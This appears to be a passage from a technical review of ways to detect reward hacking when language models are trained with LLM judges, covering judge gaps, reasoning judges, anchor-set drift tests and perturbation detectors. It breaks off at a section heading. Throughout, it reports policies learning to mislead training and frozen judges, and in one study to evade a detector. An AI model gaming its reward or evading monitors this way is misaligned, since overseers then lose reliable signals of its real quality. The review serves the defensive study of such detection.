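Exploitation lowered the policies' scores on the benchmark for their own task by between 3.0 and 11.3 points, compared with policies trained on the same data without a bonus.

For the VerInstruct policies, that benchmark was IFBench, a test of instruction following. The untrained model scored 31.7, and training without a bonus raised this to 33.3. The wording and format runs both ended at 27.3 and the self-praise run at 23.7, so all three scored below the untrained model.

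The results on HealthBench were less clear-cut. The untrained model scored 42.8, and the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4. Self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, but the wording and tone runs ended at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model. A test only for decline from the starting score would not have flagged these two runs, although exploitation had eliminated most of the improvement seen without a bonus.

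A late onset did not mean less damage. Self-praise took longest to appear on both datasets and did the most harm on both.

### Two quiet runs

The policy did not exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them in the time available.

Quiet runs are valuable because a false-alarm rate can only be measured on runs without exploitation. The six exploited runs can show how quickly a detector responds, but a detector that raised an alarm in every run would also catch all six. The quiet runs contain ordinary learning and the same flawed judge, so an alarm in one of them would be a false alarm.

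Two healthy runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A detector that raises a false alarm in half of all healthy runs would have a one-in-four chance of raising none in two. If neither run produced an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% per run, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5% with the same confidence, an engineer would need 59 healthy runs without an alarm.

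The two runs without a bonus could also serve as healthy runs for a detector that reads only rewards and answers. If the detector raised no alarms on all four healthy runs, the limit would fall from 78% to 53%. The two added runs couldn't be used to test the judge gap, because it is always zero without a bonus.

The exploited runs also contain about 1,500 steps before their onsets, which the engineer could use to check whether a detector raises alarms too readily. The engineer would have to leave out the last stretch before each onset, because the feature may already be spreading by then.

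### Detectors that read the training log

Wang and colleagues used the six onsets to compare detectors built from language models. They gave the detectors the prompts, answers and rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonuses, and did not specify which feature to look for.

An agent that the researchers designed for the task did best. It compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its estimates were off by 120 steps in total, an average of 20 per run. The gradual format run accounted for 82 of these, though the estimate for that run still fell inside the interval. Counting only the distance outside the intervals, the total error was 11 steps.

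General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also found exploitation in all six runs, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed exploitation in three runs. Giving one of them the rewards as well didn't improve its results.

The agent searched a complete log after training had ended, so it could use answers from long after the onset to work out what to look for. An engineer watching a live run has only the answers written so far. These errors are therefore not detection delays, and in two runs the agent's estimate was a few steps too early.

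Gupta and Joshi note in their survey that the agent flagged all six hacked runs. This is a good detection result, but the false-alarm rate is unknown because the researchers did not score any detector on the two quiet runs.

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a statistical change-point test. Nobody has yet used these runs to compare the agent with CUSUM on the reward curve, a forecast residual or the judge gap.

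In such a comparison, the judge gap would have an unfair advantage because it helps to define the onset. The tests would also have to run step by step, with settings chosen beforehand. When Costa and colleagues used the experts' markings to pick the best settings for each series, the detectors' accuracy scores rose by 28% on average. With only six onsets to match, an engineer could easily tune a test to look better than it is.

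## When the second judge is misled too: training with reasoning judges

The judge gap works in CHERRL because the clean judge gives no bonus for the added feature. In an ordinary run, the frozen judge may share the training judge's weaknesses. If one kind of answer misleads both, both scores rise and the gap gives no warning.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 study by Liu, Yu and colleagues from Meta and Yale, found that with some training judges, the frozen judge's score fell as the policy exploited the training judge. With others, the score kept rising, partly because the policy had learned to mislead the frozen judge too.

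### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

The frozen judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some were non-reasoning judges, which give a score straight away, and the others were reasoning judges, which write out an assessment first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, which mainly reduced badly formatted output.

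These judges then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. During these runs, the training judge and the frozen judge both scored each policy's answers to the same 1,000 held-out prompts.

### When the gap widens and when it closes

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum training score of 9, while the frozen judge's score peaked and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did not help either.

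The judge gap detects this kind of exploitation. Once the training score reaches 9, the gap is 9 minus the frozen score, so it widens by as much as the frozen score falls.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges (4 and 8 billion parameters), the training score also approached 9, but the frozen score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Because the training score was near its ceiling, the rising frozen score narrowed the gap between the two, so a test for a widening gap would not have raised an alarm.

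The researchers inspected about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned a strategy for getting high scores for bad answers, which it used consistently. Rapid late gains like these would exceed a forecast fitted to the frozen judge's early scores, but so would gains from a real breakthrough.

The strategy also misled GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so this result does not show whether the strategy would mislead other developers' models.

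It is unclear how much of the rise in the frozen score was real. The slow early gains may have been genuine, and the two Qwen policies did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy.

### Weaker reasoning judges

The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced a pattern closer to that of the non-reasoning judges. The frozen score peaked higher than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but it still fell late in training while the training score stayed high.

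Liu and colleagues also varied how much the 8B judge reasoned, training versions that wrote about 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. Policies exploited the judge with the shortest reasoning more severely than the one with medium-length reasoning, and only the judge with the longest reasoning consistently led to high frozen scores. The gap test therefore works with the weaker reasoning judges but fails with the stronger ones.

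An engineer might hope to identify the problem in advance by measuring how closely the two judges agree on a fixed set of answers. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the frozen judge | Frozen score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | falls |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | falls |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | falls |
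| 4B, reasoning, trained to imitate the frozen judge's reasoning | 85.9 | rises |
| 8B, reasoning, trained to imitate the frozen judge's reasoning | 89.3 | rises |

A training judge's agreement with the frozen judge does not predict whether the frozen judge's scores will rise. The 4B and 8B judges with scores near 86 agreed with the frozen judge almost equally well, but its scores rose only under training with the one that had imitated its reasoning. A judge that copies another's reasoning may also copy its mistakes, although the researchers did not test this explanation directly. That possibility is still a good reason not to choose a frozen judge that helped train the training judge.

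### Why a shared error cancels out

Each judge's score can be written as the answer's quality plus two kinds of error:

training score = quality + shared error + training judge's own error

frozen score = quality + shared error + frozen judge's own error

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the difference between the judges' own errors. Quality cancels out, so the gap can stay constant while the policy improves, but the shared error also cancels out.

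Suppose the average answer has a quality of 5 on the 0-to-9 scale, the training judge scores it 1 point too high, and the frozen judge is correct. The scores are 6 and 5. Later, quality falls to 3, but the policy has learned a trick that adds 4 points to both scores, so they are now 8 and 7. Both scores have risen by 2 points while quality has fallen by 2, and the gap between them is still 1.

The null hypothesis of a constant gap concerns only the disagreement between the training judge and the frozen judge, so it remains true here. Scoring more answers would only measure the same gap more precisely. Calibrating the gap does not help either, because if the frozen judge wrongly accepts a criterion, the engineer counts the training judge's acceptance of it as correct.

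Gupta and Joshi list protecting the trusted judge from exploitation as an open problem.

### A scoring guide that leaves something out

Two judges that use the same rubric also share an error if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found little exploitation in the medical run with a strong training judge. But when their panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

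The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only 8.6% of the rubric's weight was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so both judges deducted little for this damage. On prompts from HealthBench, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

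### Judges from other model families

Using a frozen judge from another developer may reduce shared error only slightly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the mistakes judges made when choosing the better of two answers. The average correlation between the errors of leading models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. For a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models, it was 0.56.

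The formula for the effective number of independent judges is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

With n = 3 and a correlation of 0.56, the panel is worth about 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss in a panel of nine judges from seven model families, which was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The study used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each item. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one.

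Mixing strong and weak judges worked better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models. The smaller models chose correctly 66% of the time on average, compared with 92% for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel.

A weak judge can still help detect drift if its error rates stay fixed. If a judge is right 66% of the time on both good and bad answers, its average score moves by 0.32 points for each point of real change. For a judge that is right 92% of the time, the average score moves by 0.84 points, so the weaker judge needs roughly seven times as many answers to detect the same change.

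But these correlations come from fixed sets of answers, and training can make judges' errors much more common. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small policy on school maths problems with judges from three model families. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 16% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 28% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27% to 89% for OLMo-2-7B. The Llama and OLMo judges started with nearly the same error rate but ended 13 points apart.

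Wang could measure these errors because the problems had answer keys. With a smaller OLMo-2 judge of 1 billion parameters, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost every answer. An engineer could include some problems with answer keys among the held-out prompts, since an answer key does not share a language model's weaknesses. However, a policy could keep solving maths problems correctly while misleading judges on open-ended questions.

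### Rewording the standard

Rewriting the frozen judge's instructions takes little work, but it did not stop the policy from misleading GPT-OSS-120B. The original instructions already told the judge to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate it. Liu and colleagues changed the prompt's format, content and structure and added rules against the policy's strategy, but the policy still misled the judge. Training with a judge that compared pairs of answers did not solve the problem either. The resulting policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, again by misleading GPT-4.1.

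Removing the rubric in the medical experiment exposed the rubric's omissions because it changed what the judges assessed, not just the wording. Removing a rubric does not protect against answers that mislead the judge, however. In the reasoning-judge study, GPT-OSS-120B had no prompt-specific rubric, and the policy still misled it. An engineer therefore needs separate checks for an incomplete rubric and a misled judge.

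### Human audits of a random sample

People can check the frozen judge by scoring a random sample of the policy's answers themselves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to use such a sample to estimate the rates at which a judge accepts wrong answers (f) and rejects correct ones (m). The engineer can then correct the frozen judge's score:

corrected pass rate = (frozen score − f) / (1 − f − m)

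Suppose an early audit finds f = 0.10 and m = 0.05, and the frozen score later reaches 0.70. Correcting the score with those error rates gives a pass rate of 0.71. But if the policy has learned to mislead the judge and f is now 0.60, the true rate is 0.29. To discover this, the engineer has to repeat the audit during training and test the null hypothesis that the frozen judge's error rates have not changed.

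The sample should be random because shared errors occur where the judges agree, so an audit of only their disagreements would never find them. Choosing answers with uncertain scores has a similar weakness, since *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that concentrating on low-confidence outputs can underrepresent confident errors. Engineers can still check disagreements more often if every answer has a known chance of selection and they weight the results to match.

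A small audit can detect a common trick. If 10% of answers mislead both judges, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the engineer needs a sample of 299 for the same chance. By the end of the Llama run, when the policy was using its strategy consistently, reading a few answers would have been enough.

Repeated audits need confidence sequences for the same reason that repeated drift tests do. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to combine audits with confidence sequences.

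The audit must also use answers from the current policy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. But GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had written those answers, so the comparison does not show how well the panel would judge a policy trained to earn high scores.

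Reviewers who follow the same incomplete rubric will miss the same problems, so some should judge the answers without it. Human reviewers may also overlook convincing factual errors, especially outside their own field. If exploitation begins between audits, they won't notice it until the next one.

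## Re-scoring fixed answers: anchor sets and perturbed answers

Human audits are expensive because each one needs new labels. An engineer can reuse the labelled answers as probes by having the training judge score them again at intervals. An unchanged judge should keep giving a probe the same score, apart from random variation, even as the policy improves. The flat null is therefore valid here, and an ordinary CUSUM can test it.

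This works only if the engineer stores answers and not just prompts. If the current policy answers the stored prompts afresh at each checkpoint, the scores rise as it learns, and the flat null fails again. Fixed prompts remove only one of the four causes of a moving score:

| What stays fixed | Better answers | Exploitation | Judge change | Changed mix of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the reward curve) | moves the score | moves the score | moves the score | moves the score |
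| Prompts | moves the score | moves the score | moves the score | no effect |
| Prompts and answers | no effect | no effect | moves the score | no effect |

### An anchor set with human labels

*Who Drifted* describes a complete monitor of this kind for companies that use a language model to judge the output of a product such as a chatbot. When the average score falls, the company needs to know whether the product has become worse or the judge has changed.

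Before monitoring starts, the engineer sets aside a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. These are the anchors. In the main configuration there are 200 of them, and after every fifth item in the stream, the monitor picks one at random and sends it to the current judge. It then calculates a rescaled gap:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so g does too, and a value of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree. The baseline is the average of g over all anchors at the start, so the test works even if the judge doesn't agree with people. If the judge is 0.1 too generous on average, the baseline is 0.55, and the null hypothesis is that the average stays at 0.55.

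The test is a series of bets against that hypothesis. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each anchor:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (baseline − g))

The monitor sets the stake, λ, from earlier results before the new score arrives. This bet gains wealth if the judge becomes harsher, and a second bet with the sign reversed gains wealth if it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected gain is zero, and the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets, so a threshold of 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%. Like a confidence sequence, the test keeps this guarantee however long monitoring lasts.

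Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the judge becomes harsher by 0.25, which lowers g to 0.375. With a stake of 1.5, each anchor multiplies the wealth by about 1.19, so it passes 100 after 27 anchors, or 135 items. For a simulated shift of this size, the paper reports a median delay of 120 items on one dataset and 140 on the other.

A separate test monitors the product's ordinary answers and raises an alarm if their quality falls more than 0.05 below its starting level. The monitor then attributes the drift by comparing the times of the two alarms:

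- **Judge:** the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or no more than W items after it, or there is no product alarm.
- **System:** the product alarm comes alone, or more than W items before the anchor alarm.
- **None:** neither test raises an alarm.

The waiting period W is necessary because a harsher judge lowers the scores of ordinary answers too, and the product test may react first.

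### False alarms and delays

The experiments used one set of human-rated chatbot answers and one set of human-rated summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The table compares three tests on the same anchor scores. The tests had to detect a real change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.072.

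| Test | False alarms, chatbot answers | False alarms, summaries | Change detected, chatbot answers | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |
| Ordinary test on a rolling window, repeated after every anchor | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page-Hinkley, with a threshold set on 60 healthy streams | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |

The rolling test fails because it repeats an ordinary test without correcting for the repetition. Page-Hinkley rarely raised false alarms but missed most of these small shifts. The betting test's median delay was 498 items for chatbot answers and 555 for summaries, or about 100 anchor scores.

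The monitor never attributed the effect of this version change to the product, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the product test reacts only to falls in score. Giving the original judge stricter instructions created a harder case, lowering most of its chatbot scores by 0.04 to 0.15. The monitor wrongly attributed this drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs with W = 50 and in 10 with W = 300.

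Too few anchors make the attribution unreliable. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the product, because the product test detected the harsher scores long before the anchor test did.

### What changes in a training run

The anchor test works during training without modification, because nothing the policy learns can alter a stored answer. The product test only tests for falls, so it cannot detect exploitation. An engineer would need to replace it with one that can, such as a test on the calibrated judge gap.

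Attribution is also less informative during training. In a product that nobody is updating, a "system" verdict is bad news. In training, the system is the policy, which is supposed to change, so the verdict could mean better answers, exploitation or a different mix of prompts. The anchors can rule out a judge change, but they can't distinguish between these causes. A "judge" verdict is more useful because it means the engineer has to refit every baseline that used the old judge's scores.

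The standard ScaleRL recipe generates 768 answers a step, so a detection delay of 498 items would be less than one step. But re-scoring one anchor for every five answers adds 20% to the number of answers the judge scores. Re-scoring all 200 anchors once every 100 steps would add only 0.3%, although a judge change could then go unnoticed for 100 steps.

A long run also needs an accurate baseline. *Who Drifted* treats the baseline as exact because it stores the original judge's scores, but a live judge may give the same answer a slightly different score each time. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average from one pass over 200 anchors has a standard error of 0.007. That is small compared with a shift of 0.07, but a test that runs long enough will report the baseline error as drift. Scoring every anchor several times at the start reduces this error.

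The engineer could detect a change without the human labels by comparing each new score with the judge's earlier score on the same answer. The labels become useful after an alarm, because they show whether the judge has moved closer to human opinion or further from it.

### A changed judge with an unchanged mean

The anchor test monitors an average, and a judge can change a great deal without moving its average. Suppose two versions of a judge score the same four answers:

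| Answer | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean and spread are the same because the new version uses the same four scores, so a test on the mean would not detect the change. But A now scores higher than B, and C now scores higher than D. If these were four answers to one prompt, GRPO would have reinforced D most strongly before the change and C afterwards.

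Comparing the answers one by one reveals the change, since every score has moved by 0.2. The engineer has to check that shift against the judge's normal variation. If an unchanged judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, two passes over the same answers differ by about 0.056 on average, so 0.2 would be a clear sign of change.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked for such changes in three pairs of open models, using most of the study's 14,882 judge calls. Both versions in each pair scored the same proposals for machine learning research. The study, published in October 2026, treats a judge as a function that assesses several qualities of an answer, weights them, adds an offset and converts the total into a score. A new version can change three parts of this function separately:

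- **Origin:** the offset changes, so all scores move up or down together and the order stays the same.
- **Direction:** the weights change, so some answers overtake others.
- **Resolution:** the conversion flattens, so different answers receive the same score.

A uniform shift in the scores has no effect on GRPO's updates, but a change of direction alters which answers the policy learns to imitate. A loss of resolution stops learning on any prompt where all the answers get the same score.

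The table shows how the scores changed on the larger sets of proposals, 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. Turnover is the share of the top-scoring 30% that changed. The last column gives the turnover beyond what the researchers found when they ran the same version twice.

| New judge version | Change in mean score, in standard deviations | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond normal variation |
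|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's mean score changed the least, by an amount that could be chance, but its new version caused the most turnover beyond normal variation. Scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and rose by 0.43 on the strongest third, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the mean. The order of the proposals also changed. Stretching the scale could explain the shifts in score but not the change in order.

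The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its choice of a top 30% was mostly arbitrary. The problem was limited to the final score. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the variation in scores, and the collapse did not occur when the same model reviewed code. Probes should therefore use the same kind of question and exactly the same judge instructions as the training run.

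Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use. It first tests whether more than half of the scores have the same value, then whether the order has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, and finally whether the scores have shifted. They chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data. On two later pairs of commercial models, the check found a shift but no loss of resolution. A larger sample confirmed this for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, although the shift was 0.73 standard deviations in that sample and 0.45 on the 48 proposals used for the check.

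### How many probes are enough?

The number of probes depends on the size of the shift the engineer wants to catch. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured real shifts in an August 2026 audit of 12 models that graded school essays. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1,000.

The average score changed in all five pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. The smallest change was a drop of 19 points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Newer versions gave lower scores in three pairs and higher scores in two, so an engineer can't assume a direction and needs a two-sided test.

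Sunkavalli then tested a simple monitor that compares the two versions' scores for each essay. With 20 essays, it had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the 19-point drop took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli advises readers to "size the monitor to the smallest shift that matters" for the decision at hand.

A standard formula gives the number of probes for an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

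number of probes ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the score changes / shift)²

In the audit, the standard deviation of the changes was between 47 and 104 points. If the standard deviation is 50, detecting a shift of 45 points takes about 10 probes, and detecting a shift of 19 takes about 55. Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of probes. The formula applies to a single check, so a monitor that checks repeatedly needs more probes.

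The choice of probes matters as well as the number. The Gemma judge became harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. If every probe came from the untrained policy, most would be weak answers, and the monitor would show a harsher judge even though the judge had become more lenient on the trained policy's better answers. An engineer can avoid this by adding answers from later checkpoints and recording each answer's baseline score on the day it is added.

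### No change at all, or no change that matters

An engineer can also test whether the judge is still the same model without looking at its scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces an inexpensive test for models that a provider runs. Some providers return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. The monitor sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records these log-probabilities.

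The log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes other users' requests in the same batch. So the monitor repeats the request, for example ten times at the start and ten times later. It averages each token's log-probability within each group, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two groups' averages. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, it repeatedly splits the 20 responses at random into two groups of ten and counts how often those groups differ by at least as much.

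The null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution. In tests on five open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single example. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a test that uses 100 algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (a particular model from a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. In one case, the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

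In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace returned log-probabilities. For the others, they look for short inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change in the model can switch its output from one token to the other, so the monitor only has to record which tokens appear. The null hypothesis is again that the model has not changed.

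A null of no change at all is a strict standard for a training judge. One step of fine-tuning would probably leave nearly all the judge's scores unchanged, and so might new graphics chips at the provider. The test detects both but can't distinguish them or show whether either affects the reward. An engineer who wants to know about every change, perhaps to make an experiment reproducible, should use this null. An engineer who wants to know whether to stop a run needs a null with a tolerance, such as "the average probe score has moved by no more than 0.02". Because scores can swap places without changing the average, a second tolerance should limit how many pairs of probes change order.

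The two tests work well together because the log-probability test uses little enough compute to run every hour, and an alarm can trigger a full re-scoring of the probes. If the probe scores are within tolerance, training can continue.

When a judge is updated on purpose, as in *J-Zero*, the null hypothesis of no change is false from the first update. Updates are meant to change some scores, so the change may soon exceed a tolerance too. The engineer could reset the baseline after each planned update and test only for unplanned changes in between, but would then miss a gradual decline across many updates. If the anchors have human labels, a better null hypothesis is that the judge's average error on them does not increase, because a harmful update would make this false and a successful one would not.

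### An unchanged judge passes every probe

A policy can exploit a judge that never changes. It moves towards answers that the judge has always scored too high, while the fixed answers stay the same. In CHERRL, the judges' weights and the bonus didn't change during training, so fixed answers would have kept their scores in all eight runs, including the six in which the policy learned to exploit the bonus.

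Adding newer answers to the probe set doesn't solve this. Suppose an answer from step 400 ends with the phrase that earns the bonus. Its first score already includes the extra 0.5, and so does every later score, so the flat null remains true. A human label for the new answer would reveal the error, but collecting that label would be a new audit rather than a re-scoring of old answers.

### Changing the format of current answers

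Another approach is to alter the policy's current answers in ways that should not affect a fair score. If the score falls anyway, the judge was rewarding something other than quality. In CHERRL, for example, an engineer could delete the closing phrase "feel free" from the answers that contain it. If the deletion left the clean score unchanged, each of those rewards would fall by 0.5, and the average fall across all answers would be 0.5 times the share that contained the phrase. This average equals the judge gap, so the engineer could measure the gap without a second judge.

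The training judge is compared only with itself, so it doesn't matter whether a frozen judge has the same weakness. But the engineer has to guess what kind of feature the policy might be exploiting.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built a detector on this idea. For each answer, a program writes five versions with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. It also writes five versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. The judge scores all of them, which gives two numbers:

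format sensitivity = original score − average score of the reformatted versions

content sensitivity = original score − average score of the reworded versions

The detector then calculates the format's share of the total:

G = format sensitivity / (format sensitivity + content sensitivity)

It flags the answer as exploitation if G exceeds 0.6. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) In one published example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and human raters gave it 7.9. Its format sensitivity was 0.08 and its content sensitivity was 0.15, so G was 0.35. Another answer repeated itself under many headings and bullet points. The judge gave it 8.2, but human raters gave it 5.1. Its format sensitivity was 0.31 and its content sensitivity was −0.12, so G was 1.63.

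The second result exposes a weakness in the formula for G, which the paper describes as a number between 0 and 1. Content sensitivity is negative whenever the judge prefers the reworded versions, and this can push G outside that range. If format sensitivity were 0.08 and content sensitivity −0.12, G would be −2, and the detector would not flag the answer even though only its format was helping the score. G can also be large when both sensitivities are trivial. For example, it is 0.67 when format sensitivity is 0.02 and content sensitivity is 0.01.

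Average format sensitivity is a safer quantity to monitor in a drift test. The null hypothesis would be that it stays at its early-training level. Better content should not change it much, but a policy that learns to earn points through headings would raise it. However, Akter and colleagues found exploitation harder to identify in instruction-following tasks, where a new heading may be a real improvement.

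### How much the perturbations contribute

Akter and colleagues tested their method while training language models on four tasks: summarization, instruction following, safety, and long answers with citations. The judge was GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B, and three people labelled each of 1,200 examples. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were exploitation, and recall is the share of exploitation cases that the detector flagged.

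The paper's headline figures are 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these match its results for summaries with GPT-4 as the judge. Across all tasks and judges, it reports 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. At the study's average exploitation rate of 17.1%, 1,000 answers would include 171 real cases. At those overall rates, the detector would flag about 180 answers, 129 correctly and 51 as false alarms.

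Those results come from three detectors combined. One applies the perturbations, another tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores, and the third looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Without the perturbations, precision falls to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%, so they add only about 4 points to each. The paper also reports that the system warned of a decline three checkpoints before people noticed it, but the example it describes in detail comes from the correlation detector, which depends on human scores.

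For reinforcement learning in games and simulated control tasks, the paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. It attributes these figures to the stress test, but its appendices attribute them to six detectors that do not perturb anything. Some of these detectors compare the reward with the agent's true performance, and others look for unusual rewards or actions. An earlier paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), had already reported the same precision and recall for the same six detectors and the same number of episodes, without any perturbation test. The figures are therefore not evidence that perturbing answers works. Detectors that need the true performance would also be of little use for open-ended questions.

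Re-scoring an answer after changing its format misses any trick that still works in the new format. An invented citation, for example, is just as persuasive to a judge in a paragraph as in a list. Akter and colleagues collected 450 examples of confident false statements, flattering agreement and invented citations. The perturbation test alone caught between 11.7% and 18.3% of each type, compared with 76.4% of the cases that depended on format.

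The test would probably also miss much of the damage in the medical run with a strong training judge, where the policy had learned to add material that the rubric rewarded. The reformatted versions stay within 5% of the original length, so they would still contain the extra material and get points for it.

### When a perturbation changes the meaning

A falling score is evidence of exploitation only if the altered answer is as good as the original. If reformatting removes a warning from a medical answer, a fair judge should lower the score.

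Akter and colleagues therefore check every altered version against the original automatically. One language model must score their similarity above 0.85, and another must give a probability above 0.7 that each implies the other. About 94% of the reformatted versions and 92% of the reworded ones passed. When people checked a sample of 100 of each type, they agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of cases.

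The detector flagged 6.2% of legitimate answers (its false-positive rate) when the altered versions passed these checks and 18.3% when reformatted versions failed them. In the example with 1,000 answers, the higher rate would mean about 152 false alarms, more than the 129 real cases detected. Stricter checks reduced the false-positive rate to 3.1%, but recall fell from 78.6% to 71.3%.

In 23 cases, people found a change in meaning that the automatic checks had missed, and the detector's scores for those answers had little relation to the human labels. These failures were most common in summaries of long texts, where losing a few words can remove a whole fact. For such summaries, the researchers recommend that people check 50 examples at each checkpoint.

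The policy may also learn to get around the test. When the researchers trained models to exploit the judge while keeping their scores stable under perturbation, precision fell to 65.9% and the false-positive rate rose to 12.3%. Adding a penalty for format sensitivity to the reward gives the policy the same incentive. Monitoring with new kinds of perturbation would help, because the policy has had no chance to adapt to them. The detector worked almost as well with three kinds that the researchers had not used to set its threshold: changing the tone, reordering sentences, and adding or removing words such as "however".

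## One simulated run tested against every baseline

Researchers tried these baselines on different models, questions and faults, so their results are hard to compare. This section applies all the tests to the same run to make their differences easier to see. The run is a worked example with invented numbers, not an experiment.

### Four endings

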